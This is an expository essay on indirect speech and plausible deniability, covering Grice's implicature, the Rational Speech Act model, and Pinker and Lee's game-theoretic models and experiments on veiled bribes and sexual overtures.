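# Plausible deniability, indirect speech and dogwhistles: models of strategic implicature

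## What is said, what is implied and what can be denied

Indirect speech conveys a request, an offer or a threat without stating it. A driver stopped for speeding might tell the officer that "maybe the best thing would be to take care of this here". Most people hear a bribe in that remark, though it mentions no money and proposes no exchange. If the officer takes offence, the driver can reply that he only wanted to save them both some paperwork. Linguists, philosophers, psychologists and game theorists have built models of such speech. Much of their work concerns plausible deniability, a speaker's ability to disown a meaning he conveyed because the audience lacks sufficient grounds to insist on it. Related models cover dogwhistles, political expressions that carry an additional message for part of an audience while the rest hear something ordinary.

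Lee and Pinker (2010), in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, used this bribe in their experiments. Hinting seems a poor way to offer it. A hint takes longer to say than a plain offer and is less explicit, and an officer who misses it will write the ticket anyway. The hint also hides little, since only a naive listener would take the words literally, as Pinker, Nowak and Lee observed in *The logic of indirect speech* (2008). They added that fifty years of research had documented how speakers veil their requests and how hearers recover them, but had left largely unexplained why speakers do this.

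Their own answer starts from the fact that the driver doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt or honest. A corrupt officer can pick up the hint and take the money, while an honest one may understand it just as well but be unable to prove a bribe beyond a reasonable doubt. Their model of the bribe shows when hinting is the driver's best choice, given the odds and the penalties. The model depends on an account of how a remark can convey an offer without stating it.

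### Saying and implicating

That account comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice, who presented it in lectures at Harvard in 1967. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice imagined two people, A and B, talking about a friend who works in a bank. A asks how the friend is getting on, and B answers that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. In mentioning prison, B says only that the friend hasn't been there, but suggests something more, perhaps that he tends to give in to temptation. Grice coined the word "implicature" for such a suggestion, which the speaker conveys beyond the literal content of the words and the hearer recovers by reasoning about why the speaker chose them.

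What a speaker says, in Grice's sense, is close to the conventional meaning of the words, but identifying it still takes some context. Someone who overhears "He is in the grip of a vice" cannot tell who "he" is, or whether he has a bad habit or is caught in a workshop tool. The driver's "this" also depends on context, so he has a little room to dispute what he said, though he has much more room to dispute what he implicated.

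Not every implicature leaves such room for denial. A speaker who says "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave" has indicated that bravery follows from being English, and the meaning of "therefore" commits him to that. Grice called this a conventional implicature. The driver's offer is a conversational implicature, which arises from the situation in which he speaks and does not depend on any single word.

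Grice's account of how hearers work out conversational implicatures starts from the observation that talk is normally a joint effort. Each party expects the other to contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that point. Grice called this requirement the Cooperative Principle and spelled it out in four groups of maxims.

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
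- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: avoid obscurity and ambiguity, and be brief and orderly.

When a remark seems to break a maxim, the hearer looks for a belief that would make it cooperative and takes the speaker to have conveyed that belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers, "I have to work." Her reply doesn't literally address his question, but Alan presumes that she is trying to answer it. He knows that going to the party is not part of her work, so he concludes that she is not going.

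The officer can reason in the same way. He has asked for a licence and is about to write a ticket. A remark about the best place to "take care of this" is irrelevant if the driver means to accept the ticket. It becomes relevant if the driver thinks they could settle the matter without one, and in Lee and Pinker's scenario the corner of a fifty-dollar bill is showing from the wallet the driver holds out.

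Grice's definition also requires that the hearer be able to see that the remark would be uncooperative *unless* the speaker held the belief in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that several different beliefs would usually make the remark cooperative. The driver may be trying to get a warning, or may believe that officers collect fines at the roadside. This is a weakness in a theory of how people understand each other, because it leaves unexplained how the officer settles on one reading. Having several possible readings also makes the hint useful to a driver who may later need an innocent one.

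### Cancelling and denying

Conversational implicatures are cancellable, or "defeasible": the speaker can withdraw one without contradicting what he said. Someone who says "Some athletes smoke" normally implicates that not all of them do, but he can consistently add "Indeed, all do". Context alone can also cancel the implicature, for instance when listeners can see that the speaker does not know all the facts. But a driver who offers an open bribe by asking "If I give you a fifty, will you just let me go?" cannot coherently add that he has no money in mind.

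An implicature must be cancellable to be deniable, because a speaker cannot plausibly disown a meaning if he would contradict himself by doing so. But Lee and Pinker point out that not every cancellable implicature is deniable in their sense. Their example is "Some men are chauvinists; indeed, all are." The second clause cancels an implicature for rhetorical effect. Nobody had a motive to disown that implicature, and the speaker wants every listener to take the sentence the same way. The driver, by contrast, has a self-interested reason to withdraw his offer in front of an honest officer but none in front of a corrupt one.

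The timing of a denial matters too. A speaker who says "some, indeed all" cancels the implicature immediately. If the driver did the same, adding that he was not offering money, he would destroy his own offer, so he waits to deny it until someone accuses him. By then, it is not enough for the denial to be consistent with what he said. In another of Pinker and colleagues' examples, a visitor tells a shopkeeper "Nice store you got there" and remarks that it would be a shame if something happened to it. He can insist without contradiction that he was admiring the shop, but hardly anyone will believe him.

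Cancellability depends on what the words allow, while deniability also depends on the evidence and on how much proof the accuser needs. An officer can be sure that a speaker was offering a bribe and still be unable to prove it. Philosophers disagree about what a speaker remains answerable for after denying an implied meaning.

### On the record and off it

Many indirect requests give the speaker no protection. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about the hearer's abilities, but the formula is so conventional that hearers rarely notice the literal meaning. Lee and Pinker, who take the distinction from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, call this *on-record* indirect speech. In *off-record* indirect speech, the utterance neither literally states the intended request, offer or threat nor uses a fixed formula for it. The driver's remark is off-record, as is a message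 to the foreman of a jury in a mob trial that mentions his wife and children and expresses confidence that he will "do the right thing".

The salt question is another example of an implied request that a speaker can cancel but not plausibly deny. A diner who insisted that he had only wanted to know whether his neighbour could reach the salt would not contradict himself, but he would sound absurd, because by convention the question is understood as a request.

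The line between the two sorts of speech can also shift as a phrase becomes familiar. An invitation to "come up and see my etchings" was presumably once oblique, but Pinker and colleagues ask whether any adult could now claim to be fooled by it. Even so, they argue, people find it less awkward than a blunt proposal. If both parties fully understand the invitation, uncertainty about what the speaker wants cannot explain the difference. Pinker and colleagues instead explain it by what each party knows about the other's knowledge.

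### Common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge between two people when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. Nobody has to think through every level. Pinker and colleagues note that a finite formula that refers to itself generates them all. If *x* is the fact, common knowledge of it is the state *y*, defined as "everyone knows *x*, and everyone knows *y*". A public event, such as an announcement that both people see each other hear, can establish all the levels at once.

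In their two-person example, Harry invites Sally up to see his etchings and she declines. Both know that she has turned down a sexual overture, but this is not common knowledge between them. Sally may wonder whether Harry thinks she was too naive to understand him, and Harry may wonder whether Sally thinks he was too obtuse to notice that she refused knowingly. Neither could have had these doubts if Harry had asked her outright to come up and have sex.

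The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* traces the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge to David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). Authors differ on what "mutual knowledge" means. In an earlier version of that entry, it means only that each person knows the fact, as when every student arrives in class knowing that the instructor will be late, whether or not any of them knows that the others know. Lee and Pinker use "mutual knowledge" to mean common knowledge, in which everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

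### The Rational Speech Act model

The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model uses probabilities to represent a version of the hearer's reasoning that Grice described in words. Unger and Buschmeier (2025), in *Conversational Implicatures*, describe RSA as a framework for broadly Gricean accounts in Bayesian terms, with beliefs that a listener updates on evidence. They trace its early applications to the simple reference games of Frank and Goodman (2012), in which a listener has to work out which object a speaker is referring to.

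The basic model has three layers. In what follows, *u* is an utterance, *m* is a state of the world that the speaker may want to convey, and P(*m*) is the listener's prior belief in that state. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so one rescales the results to add up to 1.

Literal listener: L₀(*m* | *u*) ∝ ⟦*u*⟧(*m*) × P(*m*)

Speaker: S₁(*u* | *m*) ∝ exp( α × [ log L₀(*m* | *u*) − C(*u*) ] )

Pragmatic listener: L₁(*m* | *u*) ∝ S₁(*u* | *m*) × P(*m*)

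The term ⟦*u*⟧(*m*) is 1 if the utterance is literally true in state *m* and 0 if it is false, so the literal listener discards the states that the words rule out. The speaker favours utterances that would lead this listener to the true state, with a penalty C(*u*) for long or awkward wordings. The number α controls how consistently the speaker chooses the best option. The pragmatic listener infers which state would probably have led such a speaker to choose these words.

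In the smoking athletes example, suppose that either some but not all of them smoke or all of them do. The listener initially finds the two equally likely, and the speaker can only say "some" or "all". A speaker who knows that not all smoke must say "some", because "all" would be false. If all smoke, both words are true, but "all" raises the literal listener's belief in the truth to 1, while "some" leaves it at 1/2. With α set to 1 and the costs to zero, a speaker who knows that all smoke therefore says "some" one time in three.

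| | Some but not all smoke | All smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief on hearing "some" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Speaker's chance of saying "some" in this state | 1 | 1/3 |
| Pragmatic listener's belief on hearing "some" | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The rise in probability from 1/2 to 3/4 is the implicature "not all". With a stricter speaker, at α = 4, the probability of "not all" rises to 17/18, or about 94 per cent. It never reaches certainty at any finite α, because "some" remains literally true when all athletes smoke. The implicature can therefore be cancelled in the model, since the listener still gives "all" some probability and a speaker who adds "indeed, all do" moves the listener to that reading without contradiction.

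The result depends on which alternatives the modeller lets the speaker consider. If the modeller adds "some but not all" at no cost, a speaker in either state says plain "some" one time in three. The pragmatic listener then assigns each state a probability of one half, and the implicature disappears. A cost of log 2 on the longer wording raises the listener's belief in "not all" to 3/5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar objection to Grice, since a speaker who says "some" has also passed over "several" and "13 per cent", and listeners seldom take him to be denying those.

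More important for the driver, the RSA speaker tries to raise the listener's belief in the true state. Utterance costs aside, this speaker does well exactly when the listener ends up correctly informed, so the model in effect assumes that speaker and hearer want the same thing. Grice required only that they share some immediate aim, as two people mending a car together can even if each plans to drive off and leave the other stranded. Implicatures can arise even when speaker and hearer are openly hostile. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a prosecutor asks a defendant whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery, and he answers that he took his mother to the hospital that day. He implicates that he was not at the bank, though nobody in court need suppose that he is trying to help the prosecutor.

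Models of veiled bribes and dogwhistles drop the assumption that speaker and hearer share a goal. A driver who offers a police officer a veiled bribe does not know whether the officer is corrupt or honest, so he has to use the same sentence for either. He wants a corrupt officer to be confident enough of the bribe to take the money, and an honest one to be too unsure of the bribe, or of being able to prove it, to make an arrest.

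## When a veiled bribe beats silence and an open offer

The driver can keep quiet and take the ticket, offer money outright, or hint. In the model of Pinker and colleagues, he picks whichever costs him least on average, without knowing whether the officer is corrupt or honest. The economist Thomas Schelling called this kind of difficulty, in which one party does not know what the other values, an identification problem. The driver hopes for the outcomes in the last row of this table:

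| Driver's choice | Corrupt officer | Honest officer |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Ticket | Ticket |
| Open offer | Goes free for the price of the bribe | Arrest for bribery |
| Hint | Goes free for the price of the bribe | Ticket |

On these outcomes the hint cannot lose. It does as well as an open offer with a corrupt officer and as well as silence with an honest one. But the table simply supposes that corrupt officers act on hints and honest ones do not. To find out when hinting pays, Pinker and colleagues gave each outcome a cost and made the officer's response a matter of probability:

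- *q* is the share of officers who are honest.
- *c*₀ is the cost of the bribe.
- *c*₁ is the cost of the ticket. It must exceed *c*₀, or bribing would never pay.
- *c*₂ is the cost of an arrest. It must exceed *c*₁, or bribing would always pay.
- *p* is the chance that an officer takes the remark for a bribe and acts on it, either by accepting the money or by making an arrest.

The chance *p* rises with the directness of the remark, *d*. An if-then offer ("If you let me go, I will give you $50") is the most direct, a leading question about taking care of the matter here is less direct, and a general remark about having learned one's lesson is the least. Pinker and colleagues define directness by how many readings a remark has and what proportion of them are bribes. Lee and Pinker define it by the number of inferences the hearer needs to get from the words to the offer. Neither definition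 gives a way to calculate *d* from a sentence, so researchers have to ask people how direct a wording sounds or how confident they are that it is a bribe.

### If both kinds of officer respond alike

Suppose first that corrupt and honest officers are equally likely to act on any given remark. An officer who doesn't act writes the ticket, so the driver's average cost is:

With a corrupt officer: *c*₀*p* + *c*₁(1 − *p*)

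With an honest officer: *c*₂*p* + *c*₁(1 − *p*)

Weighting the first by 1 − *q* and the second by *q*, and collecting the terms in *p*, gives:

Expected cost = *c*₁ + *p* × [ *q*(*c*₂ − *c*₁) − (1 − *q*)(*c*₁ − *c*₀) ]

Inside the brackets, the first term is the extra cost of an arrest, weighted by the share of honest officers, and the second is the saving from a successful bribe, weighted by the share of corrupt ones. Neither depends on *p*, so the expected cost is a straight line in *p* and is lowest at one end. If the first term is larger, the driver should keep *p* as low as possible by saying nothing; if the second is larger, he should raise *p* to 1 by offering the bribe openly. A hint puts *p* between these two ends, so it is never the best choice.

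The brackets equal zero when *q* = (*c*₁ − *c*₀)/(*c*₂ − *c*₀). The driver should offer the bribe openly when the share of honest officers is below this value and stay silent when it is above. (The manuscript of Lee and Pinker's paper mistakenly prints "greater than" for both cases.) With a bribe of $50, a ticket of $200 and an arrest that costs $1,000, this value is 150/950, or about 16 per cent. If half the officers are honest, silence costs $200 and an open offer costs $525 on average.

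Pinker and colleagues state this result for officers whose chance of acting rises linearly with directness, but it holds for any response curve that both kinds of officer share. The driver still does best with *p* at one extreme or the other, so a hint can beat both silence and an open offer only if the two kinds of officer respond differently to directness.

### If corrupt officers act more readily

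Now let a corrupt officer act on the hint with probability *p*_corrupt and an honest one with probability *p*_honest. The expected cost of hinting becomes:

*c*₁ − (1 − *q*) × *p*_corrupt × (*c*₁ − *c*₀) + *q* × *p*_honest × (*c*₂ − *c*₁)

Silence costs *c*₁, so the hint beats silence when:

(1 − *q*) × *p*_corrupt × (*c*₁ − *c*₀) > *q* × *p*_honest × (*c*₂ − *c*₁)

Suppose the costs are the same, half the officers are honest, corrupt officers take the hinted bribe 80 per cent of the time, and honest officers respond to the hint with an arrest 5 per cent of the time. The left side is 0.5 × 0.8 × 150 = 60 and the right side is 0.5 × 0.05 × 800 = 20. The difference is $40, so hinting costs the driver $160 on average, compared with $200 for silence and $525 for an open offer. Hinting would cost more than silence if honest officers made an arrest more than 15 per cent of the time.

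The hint must also beat the open offer, on which both kinds of officer act for certain. It does so when the bribes lost to corrupt officers who miss the hint cost less than the arrests avoided:

(1 − *q*) × (1 − *p*_corrupt) × (*c*₁ − *c*₀) < *q* × (1 − *p*_honest) × (*c*₂ − *c*₁)

In the example, this is 15 against 380. The best choice changes with the share of honest officers:

| Honest officers | Silence | Open offer | Hint | Cheapest |
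|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $200 | $69 | $83 | Open offer |
| 10% | $200 | $145 | $96 | Hint |
| 50% | $200 | $525 | $160 | Hint |
| 90% | $200 | $905 | $224 | Silence |

With these numbers, hinting is best when between about 4 and 75 per cent of officers are honest. The two conditions together show that such a range exists exactly when *p*_corrupt is greater than *p*_honest, meaning that corrupt officers are more likely than honest ones to act on the hint. The range is narrow when the difference is small.

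Pinker and colleagues consider the case where each kind of officer has a sharp threshold. A corrupt officer accepts any remark above a certain level of directness and ignores the rest, while an honest officer arrests the driver only above a higher level. A remark between the two thresholds costs the driver *qc*₁ + (1 − *q*)*c*₀, or $125 in the example. This is the lowest available cost whenever the driver might meet either kind of officer, however few are corrupt and however harsh the penalty for bribery. Assuming sharp thresholds therefore makes hinting look better than it is, because it removes the risk that an honest officer will arrest the driver for a hint.

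The risk returns if the chance of acting rises smoothly along an S-shaped curve. Pinker and colleagues note that a hint can still be optimal, provided that corrupt officers are the readier to act over some appreciable range of directness. The driver should then go on making his remark more explicit until the next step would add as much to the expected cost of arrest as it would save in tickets. In symbols, with *L*_honest(*d*) and *L*_corrupt(*d*) for the two response curves and a prime for the rate at which each rises, the best hint satisfies:

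*q*(*c*₂ − *c*₁) × *L*′_honest(*d*) = (1 − *q*)(*c*₁ − *c*₀) × *L*′_corrupt(*d*)

For instance, suppose directness runs from 0 to 1 and both curves are logistic, *L*(*d*) = 1/(1 + exp(−20(*d* − *m*))), where *m* is the directness at which an officer has a 50% chance of acting, 0.4 for corrupt officers and 0.7 for honest ones. The best directness is about 0.56 if 10% of officers are honest, 0.50 if 50% are and 0.43 if 90% are. So the driver hints in all three cases, but more vaguely as honest officers become more common.

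A driver can also approach a bribe gradually. Pinker and colleagues describe a speaker who begins with the weather, apologises for speeding, says he admires officers who do their duty, asks about a contribution to the police benevolent fund, and only then suggests settling the matter on the spot. He watches the officer's reaction at each step and can stop if it is unfriendly.

### Why an honest officer hesitates

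The advantage of a veiled bribe depends on corrupt officers needing less certainty to act than honest ones. In Lee and Pinker's example, which uses hypothetical figures, a corrupt officer wants to be 80 per cent certain that he is being offered a bribe before he takes the cash, and an honest one wants to be 99 per cent certain before he makes an arrest. The driver should then choose words that leave either officer between 80 and 99 per cent certain, though he need not do so consciously.

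The argument for a gap between them is that the two officers face different consequences if they are wrong. Some innocent drivers make the same remark, so an honest officer who arrests everyone who makes it will sometimes arrest an innocent person. He could then be charged with false arrest, and his department might have to pay damages. The offer is also hard to prove in court, and Lee and Pinker also mention paperwork. A corrupt officer worries mainly that the driver is part of a sting operation.

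Lee and Pinker remark that these considerations could easily go into a payoff matrix for the hearer, but they do not include them. In a simple version, an honest officer gains *R* from a successful arrest and loses *F* from a failed one. Arresting is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds *F*/(*R* + *F*), so a threshold of 99 per cent means that a failed arrest hurts him 99 times as much as a successful one helps. For the corrupt officer, *R* is the gain from a bribe and *F* is the loss from a mistake, so his threshold of 80 per cent means that the loss is four times the gain.

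The honest officer's threshold need not be the higher one. A department that rewarded every bribery arrest and never punished a mistaken one would lower the honest officer's threshold. Frequent stings and long sentences for officers who take bribes would raise the corrupt officer's threshold. If it rose above the honest officer's, which it could, hinting would be useless to the driver. Pinker and colleagues say only that the two response curves are unlikely to have the same shape, which is reasonable but does not establish which kind of officer is more cautious. The model shows that drivers should hint if honest officers need more convincing, but whether they do is an empirical question.

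### Lee and Pinker's experiment

Lee and Pinker tested both parts of the theory by asking students to imagine bribing a police officer. They predicted that people would adjust their directness to the odds and the costs, and would expect honest officers to be slower to act than corrupt ones. They wrote that finding no such difference between officers would clearly falsify the theory.

Fifty-one unpaid Harvard undergraduates began the online questionnaire, and 26 finished it. Lee and Pinker removed three who had given the same answer to at least four conditions in a row, leaving 23. The students imagined a road trip through a fictitious former Soviet republic where police officers falsely accused them of speeding. Each student went through four practice encounters and then eight more. Each encounter had a stated share of honest officers and stated costs for the bribe, the ticket and the fine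 for attempted bribery. The last two columns give the costs that the model implies for silence and for an open offer.

| Honest officers | Bribe / ticket / fine | Silence | Open offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40 / $80 / $400 | $80 | $40 |
| 0% | $70 / $630 / $700 | $630 | $70 |
| 10% | $30 / $60 / $300 | $60 | $57 |
| 10% | $40 / $360 / $400 | $360 | $76 |
| 90% | $30 / $60 / $300 | $60 | $273 |
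| 90% | $50 / $100 / $500 | $100 | $455 |
| 100% | $20 / $40 / $200 | $40 | $200 |
| 100% | $50 / $450 / $500 | $450 | $500 |

Lee and Pinker write that the ticket cost nearly as much as the fine, at a ratio of 9 to 10, in half of the conditions. In their printed values, this is true of only three of the eight conditions, and of neither condition with 90 per cent honest officers. Either the design was less balanced than they describe or the printed values contain an error.

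In each condition, the students divided 100 points among four wordings by how much they liked each. In the most open, the driver asked whether the officer would let him go for a fifty. In the next, he suggested that it might be best to "take care of this here", without court or paperwork. In the third, he said he knew he would have to pay for his mistake, and in the vaguest he said only that he had learned his lesson. Lee and Pinker chose these four from a set of eight because thirty other students had given them clearly different ratings for directness. The students could not choose silence, so the vaguest wording was the closest option to it.

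The students preferred vaguer wordings when more officers were honest, and the evidence for this was strong (*p* < .001 for each share compared with none). They preferred more direct wordings when the ticket was expensive, but the evidence was weaker (*p* < .05). Both results fit the model. The first also counts against the assumption that thresholds are sharp and the driver knows them exactly, because the same hint would then be best whether 10 or 90 per cent of officers were honest. It is consistent with the officers' chance of acting rising gradually, or with the driver being unsure where the thresholds lie.

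To test the second prediction, Lee and Pinker asked students how likely a corrupt officer was to accept each offer and how likely an honest one was to make an arrest. Apart from a few outliers, the students thought that both would certainly act on the open offer. For the other three wordings, they tended to think an honest officer was less likely to make an arrest than a corrupt one was to take the money (*p* < .01). The theory relies on this asymmetry to explain a driver's choice of words, which depends on what he expects officers to do. The study included no officers, so its results are not evidence of what they actually do.

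Even when every officer was corrupt, the students often gave much of their weight to vaguer wordings, although an open offer was safe and a hint could only cost the driver money. In the condition with the $630 ticket, a hint that officers missed one time in five would have cost $182 on average, against $70 for the open offer. General caution about extreme answers cannot explain this, because the students' answers bunched tightly at the vague end when every officer was honest. Lee and Pinker concede that the model does not predict this asymmetry, at least when costs are in dollars, and suggest that the students were also avoiding emotional discomfort.

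The preference for vagueness was even stronger in an early trial of the materials, when students tended to choose the vaguest wording in every condition. To make directness more comfortable, Lee and Pinker added that the driver had met the officer off duty in a bar the night before, and the students' sensitivity to payoffs appeared in this altered scenario. The practice encounters may also have contributed to that sensitivity, since they included feedback based on what the model predicted would happen to the driver. Lee and Pinker used new wordings in the main trials so that students could not repeat phrases that had worked, but students could still have learned that plain offers are dangerous with honest officers. Because the experiment used 23 unpaid students and imaginary money, it is better evidence that people can reason as the model describes than that the model explains how they usually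 talk.

### When the officer is a strategist too

In this model, only the driver plans ahead. The officers respond to directness according to fixed curves, whatever drivers do. But Pinker and colleagues say that an honest officer's risk depends on how many guilty and innocent drivers make a given remark. If hinting works, more guilty drivers will hint, which should make officers more suspicious of the hint and drivers less keen to use it. A full account needs an equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

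Mialon and Mialon (2013), in *Go Figure*, developed such a model for figurative and indirect speech in general, including irony, terse remarks and veiled bribes. They found that, under some conditions, speakers use nonliteral speech in equilibrium even when hearers reason strategically. Their model also predicts that such speech is more likely when the listener gains more from understanding it correctly. This is consistent with the threshold formula above, in which an officer with more to gain from a bribe needs less certainty before he takes the money.

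A small extension of the bribe example shows how hints can survive. Keep the same costs, with half the officers honest and thresholds of 80 and 99 per cent, and suppose that some innocent drivers remark that it might be best to take care of things here. Suppose also that for each of them *n* drivers use the same words to offer a bribe. An officer who knows this should be *n*/(*n* + 1) certain that he is hearing an offer. The outcome depends on how many would-be bribers there are:

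- With fewer than four for each innocent speaker, officers are less than 80 per cent certain. Corrupt officers ignore the remark, and hinting gains the driver nothing.
- With between four and 99, corrupt officers accept and honest ones write tickets. Every would-be briber can hint, at an average cost of $125.
- With more than 99, they cannot all hint safely. If they did, honest officers would arrest them all and a hint would cost as much as an open offer. In equilibrium, just enough of them hint to keep the ratio at 99 to one, and the rest take the ticket. Honest officers arrest three in every 16 drivers who make the remark, which brings the average cost of a hint to $200, the same as silence.

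Indirectness can survive even when officers know exactly what drivers are doing, but it needs cover, which innocent speakers supply here. In the last case, honest officers arrest three in 16 of these innocent speakers as well, which gives them good reason to choose other words. Each one who does so removes the cover for 99 bribers. If no innocent driver ever made the remark, an honest officer could be sure of its meaning, and the driver's only protection would be the difficulty of proving it in court.

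In another equilibrium, nobody hints. If no driver uses the remark to offer a bribe, corrupt officers have no reason to act on it, and a single driver gains nothing by going first. The equilibrium calculation alone doesn't explain how a new hint starts. Grice's account can help, because a corrupt officer can work out the offer from the situation without having heard those words before.

Equilibrium reasoning can also produce ordinary implicatures. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025) summarises a signalling game by Michael Franke in which the hearer interprets "some" as "some but not all". The RSA model reaches the same reading through successive updates of belief, whereas in Franke's game it follows from each side's best response to the other. But the speaker and hearer in this game both want the message understood, so it does not cover a driver who does not know whether the officer would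 take a bribe.

Mialon and Mialon's model gives a reason to think that strict laws against attempted bribery are effective. In Pinker and colleagues' model, the effect of a heavier penalty depends on whether honest officers ever act on hints. Suppose one officer in ten is honest and the other figures are as before. The driver should make an open offer if an arrest costs him less than about $480, hint if it costs more than that, and keep quiet only once the cost passes $21,800. If honest officers never made an arrest on a hint, no penalty would be high enough to make silence his best choice. Over a wide range of penalties, then, harsher punishment changes how drivers offer bribes but doesn't stop them, unless it also makes officers more willing to act on hints.

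*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018), a computer security paper, analyses a game in which a sender may deceive a receiver and a detector sometimes reveals the deception. Detectors tuned to catch as many deceptions as possible lead to more honest behaviour in equilibrium than detectors tuned to avoid false alarms. An officer who is ready to arrest only when 99 per cent certain resembles the second kind. This is only an analogy, because the sender in that game misrepresents what he is, while the driver wants some officers to understand him. But it suggests that an officer's caution, which protects innocent drivers from arrest, also encourages guilty ones to hint.

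Not every strategic model of indirect speech relies on deniability. In *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025), people's choice of words depends on their bargaining power, which the model calculates from their positions in a social network. The talk is "cheap" in that sending a message doesn't directly affect the speaker's payoff. In equilibrium, a speaker uses the same words for a group of different situations, so speech can be vague even without an honest officer to fear. *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability* (2026) keeps deniability but replaces assumed thresholds with a test of whether public information alone could justify what the hearer does.

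## Why people veil what both sides understand

For an article in *Gourmet* magazine in 2000, Bruce Feiler went to sought-after New York restaurants without a reservation and tried to bribe his way to a table. Pinker (2007), in *The evolutionary social psychology of off-record indirect speech acts*, points out that nobody has ever been arrested for bribing a maitre d', yet Feiler was frightened and imagined the outraged replies in the taxi. He handed over a folded twenty-dollar bill and mumbled that he hoped they could fit him in, or asked whether there might be a cancellation, without ever stating the deal. Every time, he got a table within four minutes. Restaurants he had phoned anonymously to ask about such payments had called them disgusting or said that a maitre d' caught taking one would lose his job.

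The bribe model explains part of this. Like the driver, Feiler didn't know in advance who would take his money. But the model depends on a penalty for guessing wrong, and there is no legal penalty here. It also doesn't explain why two people who both know what the folded bill is for are more comfortable if neither mentions it. Feiler never made an open offer, so his success doesn't show that one would have failed. Even so, most people would be as reluctant as he was to make one.

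### The cost of proposing the wrong relationship

Lee and Pinker explain Feiler's fear with a theory of social relationships by Alan Fiske. Fiske proposed that people everywhere sort their dealings into a few relational models, each with its own rule for who gets what:

- Communal sharing: people take what they need without keeping accounts, as families, couples and close friends do.
- Authority ranking: the person of higher rank takes precedence.
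- Equality matching: people take turns, divide things evenly or return favours.
- Market pricing: people trade by means of prices, wages, rents and contracts.

Lee and Pinker treat the last two as one because they think market pricing comes less naturally and people tend to revert to face-to-face exchange.

The same two people can use different models for different things. A professor and a graduate student might share places in the cafeteria queue like friends, while the professor decides who uses the laboratory equipment. Applying the wrong model causes trouble. An American dinner guest who took out his wallet to pay his hosts would cause embarrassment, though the payment would leave them better off. A passing mistake makes people feel awkward. If the breach is deliberate and sustained, they become angry, and some breaches, such as selling votes, are crimes.

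By convention, a maitre d' has authority over where and when diners sit. A diner who offers him cash proposes an exchange instead, in which the maitre d' would owe him a table. Lee and Pinker set out the possible results in the same form as the driver's:

| Diner's choice | Corrupt maitre d' | Honest maitre d' |
|---|---|---|
| No bribe | Long wait | Long wait |
| Open offer | Immediate table | Awkwardness |
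| Hint | Immediate table | Long wait |

A diner who asks about cancellations respects the maitre d's authority if the maitre d' takes the question literally, and proposes an exchange if he takes the hint. As with the police, hinting is worthwhile only if honest men are less ready to object than corrupt ones are to accept. Lee and Pinker think they would be, since a maitre d' who rebuked a diner could lose the diner's business, and that of onlookers, if the diner convincingly protested his innocence.

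They also looked for this difference in a case without money or legal risk. In their story, Michael makes a sexual advance to his colleague Lisa after dinner. Eighty-three people recruited online judged how Lisa would react to four wordings, once supposing that she was willing and once supposing that she was not, in either order. For every hint, they thought a willing Lisa was more likely to accept than an unwilling Lisa was to rebuff Michael, shun him afterwards and gossip about him (*p* < .001). The comparison was uneven because it set a single reaction against a combination of three, which is less likely than any one of the three alone.

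### Just short of certainty

The bribe model also covers restaurants and dates if embarrassment replaces the fine, but it still requires some doubt about what the speaker means or what the hearer wants, and many hints leave no doubt about either. Lee and Pinker propose that even then the speaker can deny that the hearer was certain of his meaning, that outsiders could be sure of it, or that it was common knowledge between the two of them. They call these "higher-order" kinds of deniability.

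They tested all three with 31 Harvard undergraduates, who read about a driver's bribe, Michael's advance and a professor's threat to a student's fellowship, each in four wordings from very vague to open. The students then estimated how certain the characters would be of the speaker's meaning and of each other's thoughts.

According to the argument about certainty, evidence of sexual interest comes in degrees, as when a man sits closer or gives warmer compliments, but two people are either platonic friends or they are not. They have to agree on when that has changed, usually without discussing it. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each player does best by matching the other. Thomas Schelling observed that players often settle on whatever option stands out, which he called a focal point. For example, a couple who lose each other in a department store might both go to the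 information desk.

An explicit proposition stands out at the end of a scale that starts with small compliments. Lee and Pinker suggest that people therefore use it as the point at which the hearer must accept or refuse. Below that point, she can give the speaker the benefit of the doubt as long as an innocent reading is possible, even if nobody finds it plausible.

All but one of the students judged that the officer would be 100 per cent certain of the open bribe. For the thinly veiled bribe, the median and most common answer was 99 per cent. Lee and Pinker take this one-point gap as a sign that people treat plain speech as a separate category. The answer sheet encouraged that result, because it offered 99 and 100 per cent as separate choices, labelled roughly "virtually certain" and "absolutely certain". A student who found the hint obvious but wanted to distinguish it from the open offer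 would naturally choose 99. The answers show that students recognised a difference, but not that it would change how people behave.

On a question closer to behaviour, students thought that Michael and Lisa could return to normal more easily after a vaguer advance. This fits the theory, but vaguer wordings also left Lisa less sure of what Michael meant, so the result doesn't show that going from 99 to 100 per cent certainty has a special effect.

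### Hints at second hand

A willing hearer may also want the speaker to hint, because other people could disapprove of both of them. Lee and Pinker use a scene from *Schindler's List* as an example. Oskar Schindler pours diamonds onto an SS commandant's desk to buy the release of his workers. The commandant says he isn't accepting them and is only uncomfortable with them on the table, then puts them in his pocket. Schindler knows the bribe has been accepted, so the denial must be meant for someone else.

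Lee and Pinker argue that people can pass on the meaning of a plain statement just by repeating its words. The meaning of a hint may also depend on a tone of voice, a glance or a shared history, which tend to get lost in gossip. They predicted that listeners further along a chain of gossip would be less certain what a hint meant.

The students gave the opposite answer. They judged that Lisa's friend, who only heard about Michael's hint, would be more certain of his meaning than Lisa was, and that Michael would expect the friend to be more certain still. The other two stories showed similar trends. Lee and Pinker suggest that someone in the middle of a conversation might misjudge it where a neutral observer would not. They consider the anomaly unimportant to their theory because everyone was certain about the open proposition and less certain about the hints.

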